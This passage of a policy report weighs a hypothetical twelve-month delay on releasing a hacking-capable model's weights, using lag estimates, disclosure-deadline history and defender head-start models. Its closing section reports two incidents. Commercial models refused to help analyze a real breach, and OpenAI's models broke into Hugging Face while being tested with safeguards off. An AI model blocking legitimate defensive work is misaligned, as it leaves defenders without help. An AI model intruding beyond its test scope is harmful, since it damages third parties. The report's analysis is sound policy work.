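| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| 4o4-ai | Hacking (GLM-5) | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Overall ability | 4–8 months |
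| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The estimates for hacking all fall between about four and seven months, but they differ in most other ways. CAISI's comparisons put GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than overall. Epoch AI also placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues' comparison with Mythos Preview would shorten the lag by about two months.

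The gap between public and private benchmarks may be more important. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a lag of four months on a set of mainstream benchmarks but up to eight on tests of the longest task a model can complete. AISI suspects that developers who trail the leaders do more to train their models for popular public tests. Its other explanation is that open models have more trouble with long tasks. Either way, a lag based on well-known tests could make attackers look closer to having a substitute than they are.

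All these figures also measure past delays. If an open model matches a closed model from four months earlier, catching up with that model took four months, but matching the next jump could take longer. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb notes that GLM-5.2 matched the score of GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both. Larkspur's developer needs to know when an open model will match Larkspur, and it can't be sure until that happens.

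There is much less evidence to draw on for Larkspur's virology abilities. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities, and the table has no separate estimate for dangerous biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models in its comparison, but that measures how often the model answers, not how good its answers are.

AISI already has a test that could measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. It asks models to write laboratory protocols and scores each protocol out of ten. A score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. Closed models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. If AISI published the date when an open model first did the same, a drafter would know the lag for at least one relevant skill. Until then, applying a hacking lag of four to seven months to Larkspur's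 virology would be a guess.

### From lag to an attacker's wait

Commey distinguishes the lag from the time a particular attacker needs to get an adequate substitute, which formal models represent as a substitution rate. A well-funded attacker could steal a model, buy access to one through an intermediary, or develop its own, so it might not have to wait for an open one.

A rival can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. It suggests that distillation may help explain why K3 did so much worse than US models on exploits. If so, the method may copy general ability more easily than advanced hacking. Larkspur's hosted service would give rivals access to its model's answers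 from March 1, 2027, so they could try distillation while the weights were still private.

Foreign releases limit what a national rule can achieve. Both open models in AISI's published comparison are Chinese, so a delay that applied only to US developers would have left the 4-to-7-month result unchanged. But Chinese policy could lengthen the lag. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding flaws. Their effect on the lag would depend heavily on whether the final rules cover published weights.

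Other attackers have to wait longer than the lag because they lack the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips used for AI. Cornelißen gives a minimum of 217 GB for GLM-5.3 and calls the hardware requirement brutal. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on one 80 GB chip, and the smaller version needs only 16 GB of memory. People can also rent chips or pay a company to run an open model for them, which weakens the hardware barrier. But renting costs money and leaves records that a criminal may want to avoid.

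This barrier also falls with time. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year. If that still holds and applies to hacking, a model as good as Larkspur could run on a gaming computer by about March 2028, when the twelve-month delay ends. Many more people could then use it privately.

Attackers also need some skill. The Last Ones starts with the attacker inside the network and contains a path known to work. A real attacker has to choose a target, get in and stay hidden. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 could solve attack scenarios that closed models had first solved only in early 2026. It attributed the remaining gap less to security knowledge than to the reliability needed to keep a long attack going. A skilled human can take over when a model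 gets stuck, so professionals may benefit from an open model months before amateurs can.

### How long developers have waited

Commey compares five releases, chosen to illustrate different approaches. The table adds GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on October 24, 2026.

| Model | From announcement to full weights | What happened first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 264 days | OpenAI released smaller versions |
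| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Same day | No public wait |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Same day | No public wait |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Same day | OpenAI postponed the launch for safety testing |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 11 days | Customers could use the hosted model |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | 14 days | Z.ai and selected security partners tested the model |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Up to 11 days planned | Moonshot had already removed hacking data from the training material |

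The same-day figure for gpt-oss does not include a delay before the announcement. OpenAI had planned to release the model in mid-July 2025. On July 12 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time to run safety tests and review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Altman gave no new date. Aidan Clark, who led the research, said that "this one can't be deprecated", or retired. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI also tested what the model could do after fine-tuning for harmful purposes.

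That postponement had a condition and no deadline, but the condition concerned the developer's own tests, as it did with GLM-5.3. Z.ai ran its tests with outside security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The wait for Kimi K3 gave AISI and CAISI time to publish their first results four days before the weights came out, though Moonshot had not made the release depend on those results. None of the seven releases depended on a defense milestone.

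The recent waits were also much shorter than the lag. Eleven or fourteen days may be enough to test a model, but a hospital would have to move very quickly to learn about a flaw, test the fix and install it in that time. GPT-2's 264-day wait was longer than every current estimate of the hacking lag in the table above.

### Leading and trailing developers

Suppose Larkspur is the best hacking model of any kind when it opens on March 1, 2027. If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, an open substitute would appear between July and October. The remaining five to eight months of the twelve-month delay would then have little effect on attackers who could run the substitute. If rival closed models had reached the same level in December 2026, the substitute could arrive between April and July. If an equally good open model already existed in March, delaying Larkspur would gain almost no time.

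Defenders should plan for a substitute in July, the early end of the range, because they will be unprepared if they count on October and it comes sooner. The developer should use October, the late end, when deciding when to publish the weights. If it publishes in July because it expects a substitute that month, and none appears until October, it will have given attackers three extra months with the capability.

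If Larkspur's developer is itself the leading publisher of open weights, its own past releases largely determine the measured lag. The developer then can't treat the lag as independent of its own decisions, and has to estimate when the next-best open developer would catch up.

A delay gains little time if another developer soon releases a model that is at least as capable. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Moonshot would still have published the stronger Kimi K3 on July 27, so the delay would have gained less than two months. GLM-5.3 had a longer lead. In mid-September, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and at the end of October Irregular still had no better result from an open model. Z.ai's two-week wait ended on August 28, but by waiting longer, Z.ai could probably have kept that level of ability out of public weights for at least two more months.

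Moonshot has adopted its own rule for this situation, saying it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5 to 81.0 percent, though it still did better than its predecessor.

Whether this restraint protects anyone depends on what Moonshot means by the frontier. If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could publish the world's strongest open hacking model and still keep its promise, as long as a closed model was stronger. Attackers could then use, without monitoring, a capability they could previously get only through someone else's monitored service. A rule for Larkspur should therefore compare it with the best model whose weights are already public, and account separately for attackers who can get a comparable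 model in other ways.

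## What software disclosure deadlines show about fixed dates

Nobody has yet tested how a long fixed delay for releasing weights compares with a defense milestone, but security researchers have faced a similar choice for decades. A researcher who reports a flaw to the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the software) can either publish the technical details after a set number of days or wait until the vendor has fixed it. Publication helps defenders judge the danger, but it also helps attackers exploit the flaw, and it cannot be undone.

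### Waiting for the vendor

For more than a decade, Google's security researchers let vendors choose when flaws were made public, because they thought publishing before a fix existed would expose users needlessly. Under this approach, many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed, according to the policy page of Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The delays mattered more because attackers regularly found the same flaws.

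CERT/CC, a coordination center that collects reports of software flaws and passes them to vendors, had already switched to a deadline. Hernan (2000) announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that from October 9, 2000, the center would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required changes to a technical standard.

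CERT/CC argues in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that shortening its 45-day deadline wouldn't realistically help, because large organizations already find it hard to meet. It also doubts that flaws would stay secret without a deadline, because people who see no responsible way to publish them often do so on their own to force the vendor to act.

### Ninety days and its amendments

Project Zero started in 2014 with a 90-day disclosure deadline. Other organizations' deadlines ranged from 45 days (CERT/CC) to 120, and Google (2015) called 90 days middle-of-the-road. Project Zero has since changed the rule several times.

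In 2015, Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors that committed to releasing a patch within it. Many vendors release patches monthly, so a scheduled release could fall just after a deadline, and one vendor's was due two days after. Project Zero also moved deadlines that fell on weekends or US public holidays to the next working day.

Until 2020 Project Zero usually published a flaw once the vendor had fixed it, even if that was well before day 90. A vendor that worked quickly therefore gained no extra time for its users to install the patch. Some vendors also wrote hasty patches that attackers could get around with small changes, and some found it hard to predict when Project Zero would consider a flaw fixed. Willis (2020) announced a one-year trial in which the team would publish on day 90 by default, however early the fix came. Vendors could use all 90 days to write a thorough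 patch, or finish sooner to give users more time to install it.

Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how fast vendors wrote patches, and vendors still complained that details came out before most users had installed them. Project Zero then set separate periods for writing and installing patches. Vendors had 90 days to write a patch, and users had another 30 days to install it before the team published the details. If a vendor missed the 90-day deadline, the team published immediately. Willis hoped to move to 84 and 28 days in 2022 and then shorten both periods gradually, but the team was still using 90 and 30 in July 2025.

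By then Project Zero had found another delay. A chip company might fix a driver, for example, but phone makers still have to build that fix into their own updates. Willis (2025) calls this the "upstream patch gap". As a trial, the team began announcing each report within about a week of making it, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. Phone makers could then ask the chip company about the fix before it was ready.

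The table shows when Project Zero would publish the same flaw under each version of its rule. The middle column assumes the vendor asked for a grace period when one was available.

| Rule | Vendor fixes it on day 20 | Vendor fixes it on day 100 | Vendor never fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to early 2015 | Around day 20 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| February 2015 to 2019 | Around day 20 | Around day 100 | Day 90 |
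| 2020 | Day 90 | Day 100 | Day 90 |
| 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 120 | Day 90 |
| Announced November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |

Larkspur's twelve-month delay has the same weakness as the 2020 trial. It gives everyone a single period to find flaws, write fixes and install them, and people working on the early steps have little reason to leave time for installation. If vendors finish their patches in February 2028, hospitals will have only days to install them before the weights are released.

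### Why a deadline can beat both alternatives

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled disclosure as a game between a public body that sets the deadline and a vendor that decides when to release its patch. In their model, the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write a patch and short enough to make it hurry.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that writing a patch in *t* days costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by *t*, so a faster patch costs more. While the flaw is secret and unpatched, attackers who found it independently do $1,000 of damage a day. Once it is public, the damage is $10,000 a day until the patch arrives. Every user installs the patch immediately. The vendor bears a quarter of the damage, perhaps through lost sales, and its customers bear the rest.

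With no deadline, the vendor finishes in 120 days, because that minimizes its own cost of 3,600/*t* + 0.25*t* thousand dollars, where *t* is the number of days it takes. The cost to everyone is 3,600/*t* + *t* thousand dollars, which is lowest at 60 days, so the vendor takes twice as long as it should. After publication, each day of delay costs the vendor $2,500 instead of $250, which is enough to make it finish by day 38 but no sooner.

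| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of patch | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately | Day 38 | $95,000 | $379,000 | $474,000 |
| 30 days | Day 38 | $95,000 | $109,000 | $204,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Never publish | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

In this example, a 30-day deadline is worse than none because the flaw is public for eight days before the patch is ready. The best deadline also depends on how well attackers can find flaws on their own. If they improve enough that the damage before publication rises to $4,000 a day, the best deadline drops from 60 days to 38. A shorter deadline would expose users without speeding up the patch, and CERT/CC gave much the same reason for not going below 45 days.

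A later model, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, adds users who may decide an update isn't worth the trouble of installing. Disclosure, which in this model means releasing the update, can be the best policy only if attackers can easily find unknown flaws. If finding them is hard, attackers may learn from the update about a flaw they would otherwise have missed, leaving users who skip the update worse off. The same reasoning applies to Larkspur's weights once attackers have a substitute.

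### What the record shows

Vendors meet most of Project Zero's deadlines. Between February 2015, when the two-week grace period began, and July 2025, the team tracked 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238, about one in eight of the total, during the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. Project Zero therefore reports that vendors fixed 96.9 percent under deadline. But only 84.5 percent met the original 90 days, almost the same as the 85 percent that Google reported in early 2015 for its first 154 fixed flaws.

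Schoen (2022) found that the average time to fix a flaw fell for a time, from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Over the three years, the average was 25 days for Linux, 44 for Google's own products and 83 for Microsoft, whose monthly release schedule may have slowed its fixes. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that the averages may partly reflect which products the researchers chose to study.

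These figures can't show how much the deadline itself contributed, because every flaw had one. Vendors may also have handled Project Zero's reports faster than other people's, as Schoen acknowledges. The team's best before-and-after evidence is that one vendor responded 40 percent faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested the effect more directly with data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information service. They found that when a vendor had not yet released a patch, disclosure raised the chance of a release at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched more severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than companies with closed code. Disclosure was not random, so some of the difference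 may come from the kinds of flaws that people disclosed. But the result supports the 2008 model's central claim that publication puts pressure on vendors.

Faster patches don't necessarily make software much safer overall. An earlier study by Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software quality, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical model of AI release decisions.

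Project Zero's figures also record when a vendor makes a patch available, not when users install it. Even releasing a finished patch can take weeks. In Schoen's sample of 75 flaws in open-source browser code, Chrome's developers took an average of 5 days to put a fix in the public source code and another 25 to ship it. For WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, the fix took an average of 12 days to reach the public code and another 61 to ship. Attackers could therefore study a fix for two months, on average, before Safari users could install it. A drafter can't use the 96.9 percent figure to estimate how many hospitals will be safe by March 2028, because it doesn't count installed patches.

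### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Landolt and colleagues list three conditions under which a disclosure deadline protects users. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must patch it before anyone else rediscovers it, and turning the patch into an attack must take long enough for users to update. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. Security expert Himanshu Anand makes a similar argument in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. By July, organizations might have had only hours to install a patch after a flaw became public, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Microsoft alone released fixes for more than 600 flaws that month, a record.

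On November 13, Project Zero abandoned its 90-and-30-day rule. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another 30 days mainly gives users a false sense of safety. The team will publish the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The period will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

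Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Shepherd (2026) notes in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that the new deadlines will apply to volunteer open-source maintainers as well as companies.

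It is unclear whether vendors can keep up. They took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, when Project Zero reported far fewer of them. AI may help vendors write patches faster, but if many still need more than 30 days, the new rule will expose users just as the 30-day deadline did in the example above.

Project Zero also had an administrative reason for the change. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich writes that negotiating with vendors over whether each flaw is fixed or qualifies for a grace period is becoming unmanageable. A fixed date avoids these arguments, which a certifier checking Larkspur's milestone could have with thousands of organizations.

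Researchers are shortening their disclosure deadlines to 30 days because keeping a flaw secret protects users less than it used to. Withholding Larkspur's weights still protects people until a substitute appears, which could take months. The shorter deadlines therefore don't show that 30 days is long enough to withhold weights.

The shorter deadlines do affect what happens during the wait. If Larkspur's developer followed Project Zero's schedule and reported a flaw on April 1, 2027, it would publish the flaw on May 31, nine months before releasing the weights. Attackers could then exploit the flaw with whatever models they already had, so a hospital that planned to install the fix just before March 2028 would be vulnerable until then. If Larkspur found a flaw on February 20, 2028, vendors would have only ten days to respond before the release.

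### Where the comparison with open weights breaks down

Marks based his release protocol on this practice, but a software flaw is a much smaller problem than a model. A report to a vendor describes one weakness, which the vendor can reproduce and fix. People who download Larkspur can use it to look for weaknesses nobody has reported, including in software that doesn't exist yet. Patching everything Larkspur found during closed deployment would leave fewer weaknesses to find, but wouldn't show that none remained.

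Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw has little short-term effect on attackers, because it usually releases only one part of what an attack requires, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have found another way in. It also publishes very few unfixed flaws, and patches usually follow soon after. Larkspur could supply the missing parts, which would help less skilled attackers most. It would also give attackers more unfixed flaws to use. If Larkspur found 10,000 flaws, about as many as defenders found with Mythos Preview, and vendors left 3.1 percent unfixed, as they have with Project Zero, attackers would have about 310 to choose from.

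A disclosure deadline works by pressuring the one organization that can write the patch. Larkspur's release date would instead pressure thousands of hospitals, water companies and small businesses, many with no security staff. Each has some reason to protect itself before the date, but none can meet the deadline for the others. The developer that chooses the date may lose little if these organizations are late.

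Even Project Zero has made exceptions for difficult cases, extending 10 of 2,103 deadlines by July 2025. The longest wait was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors from several companies. Project Zero also waited between 136 and 174 days to publish four flaws in Samsung's Exynos phone modems. These cases are a better guide to Larkspur than the average software bug because a fix had to pass through several organizations. A fixed date with no single vendor has at least one precedent. According to *Thoughts on open source AI*, Google gave everyone who used SHA-1, a method of checking that data hasn't changed, 90 days to stop before it published a working attack.

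Project Zero normally refuses to give its reports to other affected organizations before publication because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent standards for who gets included. A developer would have to manage the same risks during a defender-first window, when only selected defenders would have access to Larkspur.

The comparison is weakest for biology. A vendor can usually patch software within three months, but a vaccine or a new screening system may take years. Marks notes that biosecurity researchers generally discourage open discussion of weaknesses, partly because the weaknesses are so hard to fix. Gene drives, for example, are a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who proposed them, told nobody about the idea until he was sure it favored defense. The software disclosure record would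 not support a 90-day rule for Larkspur's virology advice.

Because disclosure deadlines are weakening, Landolt and colleagues shift the timing decision to the AI developer. In their analysis, giving defenders a new model before the public protects them better than releasing it to everyone at once or keeping it from everyone. The head start matters because a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. But the analysis assumes that attackers stay a full generation behind until the public release. If a rival published a substitute for Larkspur halfway through the head start, defenders would lose much of their advantage.

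## Calculating whether a waiting period protects anyone

A head start protects people only if defenders finish their work before attackers catch up. Commey derives a formula for the chance of this from how fast defenders work, how fast attackers find a substitute, and how long the developer waits before publishing the weights. Nobody has measured the first two for a real model, but a drafter can still use the formula to see when a longer wait is worthwhile.

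### The formula, step by step

The formula describes a defender-first window, which protects people only once the selected defenders have deployed the defenses the model helped them build, such as patches on hospital computers. The window works if they finish before attackers get a substitute for the model and before the developer publishes the weights.

Commey assumes that defenders finish at a steady rate of μ (mu) per year and that attackers find a substitute at a steady rate of λ (lambda) per year. The wait lasts τ (tau) years. A steady rate means that the chance of finishing in the next week is the same however long the work has already taken. The average time needed is one year divided by the rate, so if μ is 2.5, defenders need an average of 0.4 years, or 4.8 months.

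1. The chance that defenders are still working after *t* years is *e*<sup>−μ*t*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718. If μ is 2.5, that chance is 29 percent after six months.
2. The chance that they finish in a very short period d*t* at that point is μ*e*<sup>−μ*t*</sup> d*t*.
3. The chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>.
4. If the two sides' progress is independent, multiplying these gives the chance that defenders finish at that moment and are in time: μ*e*<sup>−(μ+λ)*t*</sup> d*t*.
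5. Adding up the chances for every moment from the first day to the release gives the formula:

> Chance of protection in time = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(μ+λ)τ</sup>)

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the developer never published the weights. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side has finished by release day. A longer wait increases only the expression in brackets, which can't exceed 1.

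### Why extra months soon stop helping

The table shows the chance of protection in time for waits of different lengths.

| Defenders' average time | Average time to a substitute | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 5 months (λ = 2.4) | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
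| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 2 years (λ = 0.5) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The rates with 12.6-month and 3-month substitutes are Commey's own examples. The five-month average is only an illustration, chosen because it falls within AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months for hacking.

If each side takes five months on average, the chance that neither has finished halves about every seven weeks. It is 9 percent after six months and less than 1 percent after a year. Another month of waiting can help only if neither side has finished, so the first month adds 17 percentage points to the chance of protection, the seventh adds 1.5 and the twelfth adds 0.2.

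Speeding up the defenders raises the chance of protection much more than lengthening the wait. If hospitals needed 2.4 months on average instead of 4.8, a six-month wait would give a 0.66 chance of protection, whereas even an endless wait gives only 0.51 at the original speed.

Extending a long wait still helps when the defense is slow to build and the capability is slow to be copied, as in the last row. Those rates are invented, but they could describe a biological defense that takes years to build against a capability that few developers can copy. Extending the wait from one year to two would raise the chance from 0.32 to 0.43. A twelve-month delay could therefore be longer than useful for Larkspur's hacking ability but too short for its virology ability.

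The value of λ depends on every route to a substitute. If the routes are independent, their rates add. Suppose attackers would wait an average of five months for an open model and two years for a chance to steal a closed one. The combined average is just over four months, and the chance that a six-month wait provides protection falls from 0.47 to 0.43. λ can also be estimated from forecasts. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about the program that gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview, predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If the average time to a substitute falls in that range, the chance that a six-month wait provides protection is between 0.50 and 0.59.

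### What steady rates leave out

The formula assumes a steady rate of deployment, which gives defenders some chance of finishing in the first week. A real hospital has to receive a patch, test it and schedule the installation, so very short waits probably achieve less than the formula suggests. If deployment always took exactly 4.8 months, a three-month wait would protect nobody. Any wait longer than 4.8 months would give a 0.38 chance of protection, assuming the same five-month average for a substitute.

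Substitutes may also arrive unevenly. If a rival's open model arrived exactly five months after Larkspur, a five-month wait would give hospitals a 0.65 chance, and waiting longer would not improve it. A drafter who knows when a rival will release a model should use that date instead of an average.

Commey's formula also treats the defense as a single deployment that is either finished or not, but Larkspur's milestone concerns thousands of systems. If each finishes at its own time and μ is 2.5, half will have their fixes after a little over three months, but reaching 90 percent will take about eleven. If attackers take five months on average to find a substitute, the chance that they still lack one by then is only 11 percent. Most of the delay would be spent waiting for the slowest hospitals, probably after attackers had found another model. Those hospitals' patches would still protect against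 attackers who use the substitute, but the case for withholding the weights until the last hospital has installed the fixes is weaker.

The formula also makes the wait look better than it is by assuming that every patch works and leaving out the chance that a selected defender leaks the model. It makes the wait look worse by leaving out unselected defenders who find a substitute of their own.

### Comparing the wait with other policies

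Even if a waiting period is likely to protect people, it may not be the best policy, because waiting has drawbacks and release has benefits. Commey uses a larger model to compare four policies: keeping the AI model closed, publishing the weights after a defender-first window, publishing immediately with safeguards, and publishing immediately with almost none.

The calculation separates sophisticated attackers, who can look for substitutes, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is easy to get. By assumption, sophisticated attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, but the safeguards deter many opportunistic ones. Each policy's score is the value of access minus the harm from attacks and a one-time penalty for releasing weights, which nobody can take back. Higher scores are better, but the units have no everyday meaning.

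Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and recorded which policy scored best each time. Another run of the same size used inputs drawn from wider ranges.

| Policy | Score at baseline | Best in the main run | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
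| Closed access only | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate release, few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

At the baseline, the best window lasts 1.72 years, but this is not a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed. It also seems to conflict with the formula, which gives a 0.70 chance of protection after one year and only 0.72 after 1.72 years. The best window is longer in the larger model because waiting also postpones opportunistic misuse and the loss from an irreversible release. At the baseline, opportunistic misuse during the window is about a tenth of what it would be after a release with safeguards.

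That reason for a long wait is weaker if the substitute is a public model. In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers may steal a substitute or buy one privately, which doesn't help opportunistic attackers. But anyone with suitable hardware can use a public substitute, so withholding Larkspur would then hold back few opportunistic attackers. The larger model doesn't account for this.

All the inputs are assumptions. Immediate release was best in 43.6 percent of the combinations that Commey chose to test, which doesn't mean it has a 43.6 percent chance of being best. The shares depend heavily on the ranges used for the inputs. Closed access was best 7.7 percent of the time with narrow ranges and 32.3 percent with wide ones. Many of the results were also close. In the main run, 118 of the defender-first window's 642 wins were by less than 0.01.

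Better estimates of λ, the rate at which attackers find substitutes, would settle only part of the question. In the main run, closed access won 25.3 percent of the time in the lowest quarter of λ's range and 12.9 percent in the highest. The amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more, with closed access winning 2.5 percent of the time where misuse was lowest and 38.2 percent where it was highest. Nobody has measured how many people would attack only if the weights were public.

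Commey's advice to tie windows to concrete milestones depends less on these numbers, because a twelve-month window protects almost nobody if defenders deploy little during it. The milestones would include tested patches, protected assets, and coverage of the open-source components that other software uses. The developer should review its release decision if promised defenses fail to appear or a foreign developer publishes a comparable model.

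### Breaking the race into stages

Landolt and colleagues replace the two steady rates with the separate jobs that attackers and defenders must do. In their model, a laboratory first chooses when to release a new AI model. A defender and an attacker then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 one-week rounds.

The defender's jobs run from finding a flaw to shipping a tested patch, which users then install gradually over nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit. The exploit does damage every week the attacker uses it, but less as more users install the patch. The attacker can also work out the flaw from a patch the defender has shipped. Each side attempts one job a week, and a better AI model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

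The laboratory can release the new model at once, give the defender a head start of some weeks, or release nothing for all 48 weeks. The researchers work backward from the last week to find each side's best strategy, then choose the option with the best result for the laboratory, counting both the defender's losses and a penalty for each week of delay.

The researchers estimated the weekly success rates using five AI personas, including a malware specialist, a threat analyst and a compliance officer, all running on GPT-5.1. The personas read benchmark results and estimated how often each of five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, would help someone complete each job. For Mythos Preview, the average estimates were 31 percent for finding a flaw, 26 percent for building an exploit, 31 percent for writing a patch and 37 percent for testing one.

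These averages show why a head start could help. The expected time for each job is one week divided by its success rate, and shipping a finished patch takes one more week. The table adds up the times for a single flaw.

| Who has which model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
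| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker saves more time than the defender does, partly because its biggest improvement is in building exploits. If only the defender has it, the patch ships before the exploit is ready on average, although users still need up to nine weeks to install the patch.

In the full game, the best choice for Mythos Preview was a 24-week head start, which lowered the attack rate from 0.34 under an immediate public release to 0.27. For each of four upgrades between models, some head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of trials that varied the success rates at random within the range of the personas' disagreement. But the best length varied, and with one flaw instead of two, it was about 12 weeks for Mythos Preview.

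The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks, because the length depends on a weekly cost of delay that the researchers chose and a conversion from rounds to weeks that nobody has checked against a real rollout. The trials may also understate the uncertainty, because five personas running on one model probably share many of its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts.

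The assumption that attackers have no substitute during the head start matters even more. With the five-month average used above, the chance that attackers would still lack a substitute after 24 weeks is only about one in three.

There is some evidence that a head start can produce fixes. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as were found with Opus 4.6, according to Landolt and colleagues. But Mozilla writes Firefox and can send updates directly to its users. A hospital that runs old medical software depends on a vendor for the patch and may have to stop using a machine to install it.

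Larkspur's twelve-month delay also differs from the head start in this game because some of the hosted model's paying customers may be attackers. Defenders have an advantage only if the developer's classifiers and account checks keep attackers from using Larkspur's hacking ability, but these controls can also stop defenders from using it.

### What waiting can cost defenders

After Hugging Face's July 2026 break-in, commercial models refused to analyze the attack, so its staff turned to GLM-5.2. The attack ran from July 9 to July 13, and the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

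Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack code. With GLM-5.2, the staff worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions, traced the intrusion and listed the exposed credentials in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials from reaching an outside company.

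Safeguards did not hinder the attacker in this way. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own models had broken in while the company was testing their hacking skills with the usual refusals reduced and the production classifiers turned off. OpenAI had added Hugging Face to its trusted access program by July 21, eight days after the attack ended.

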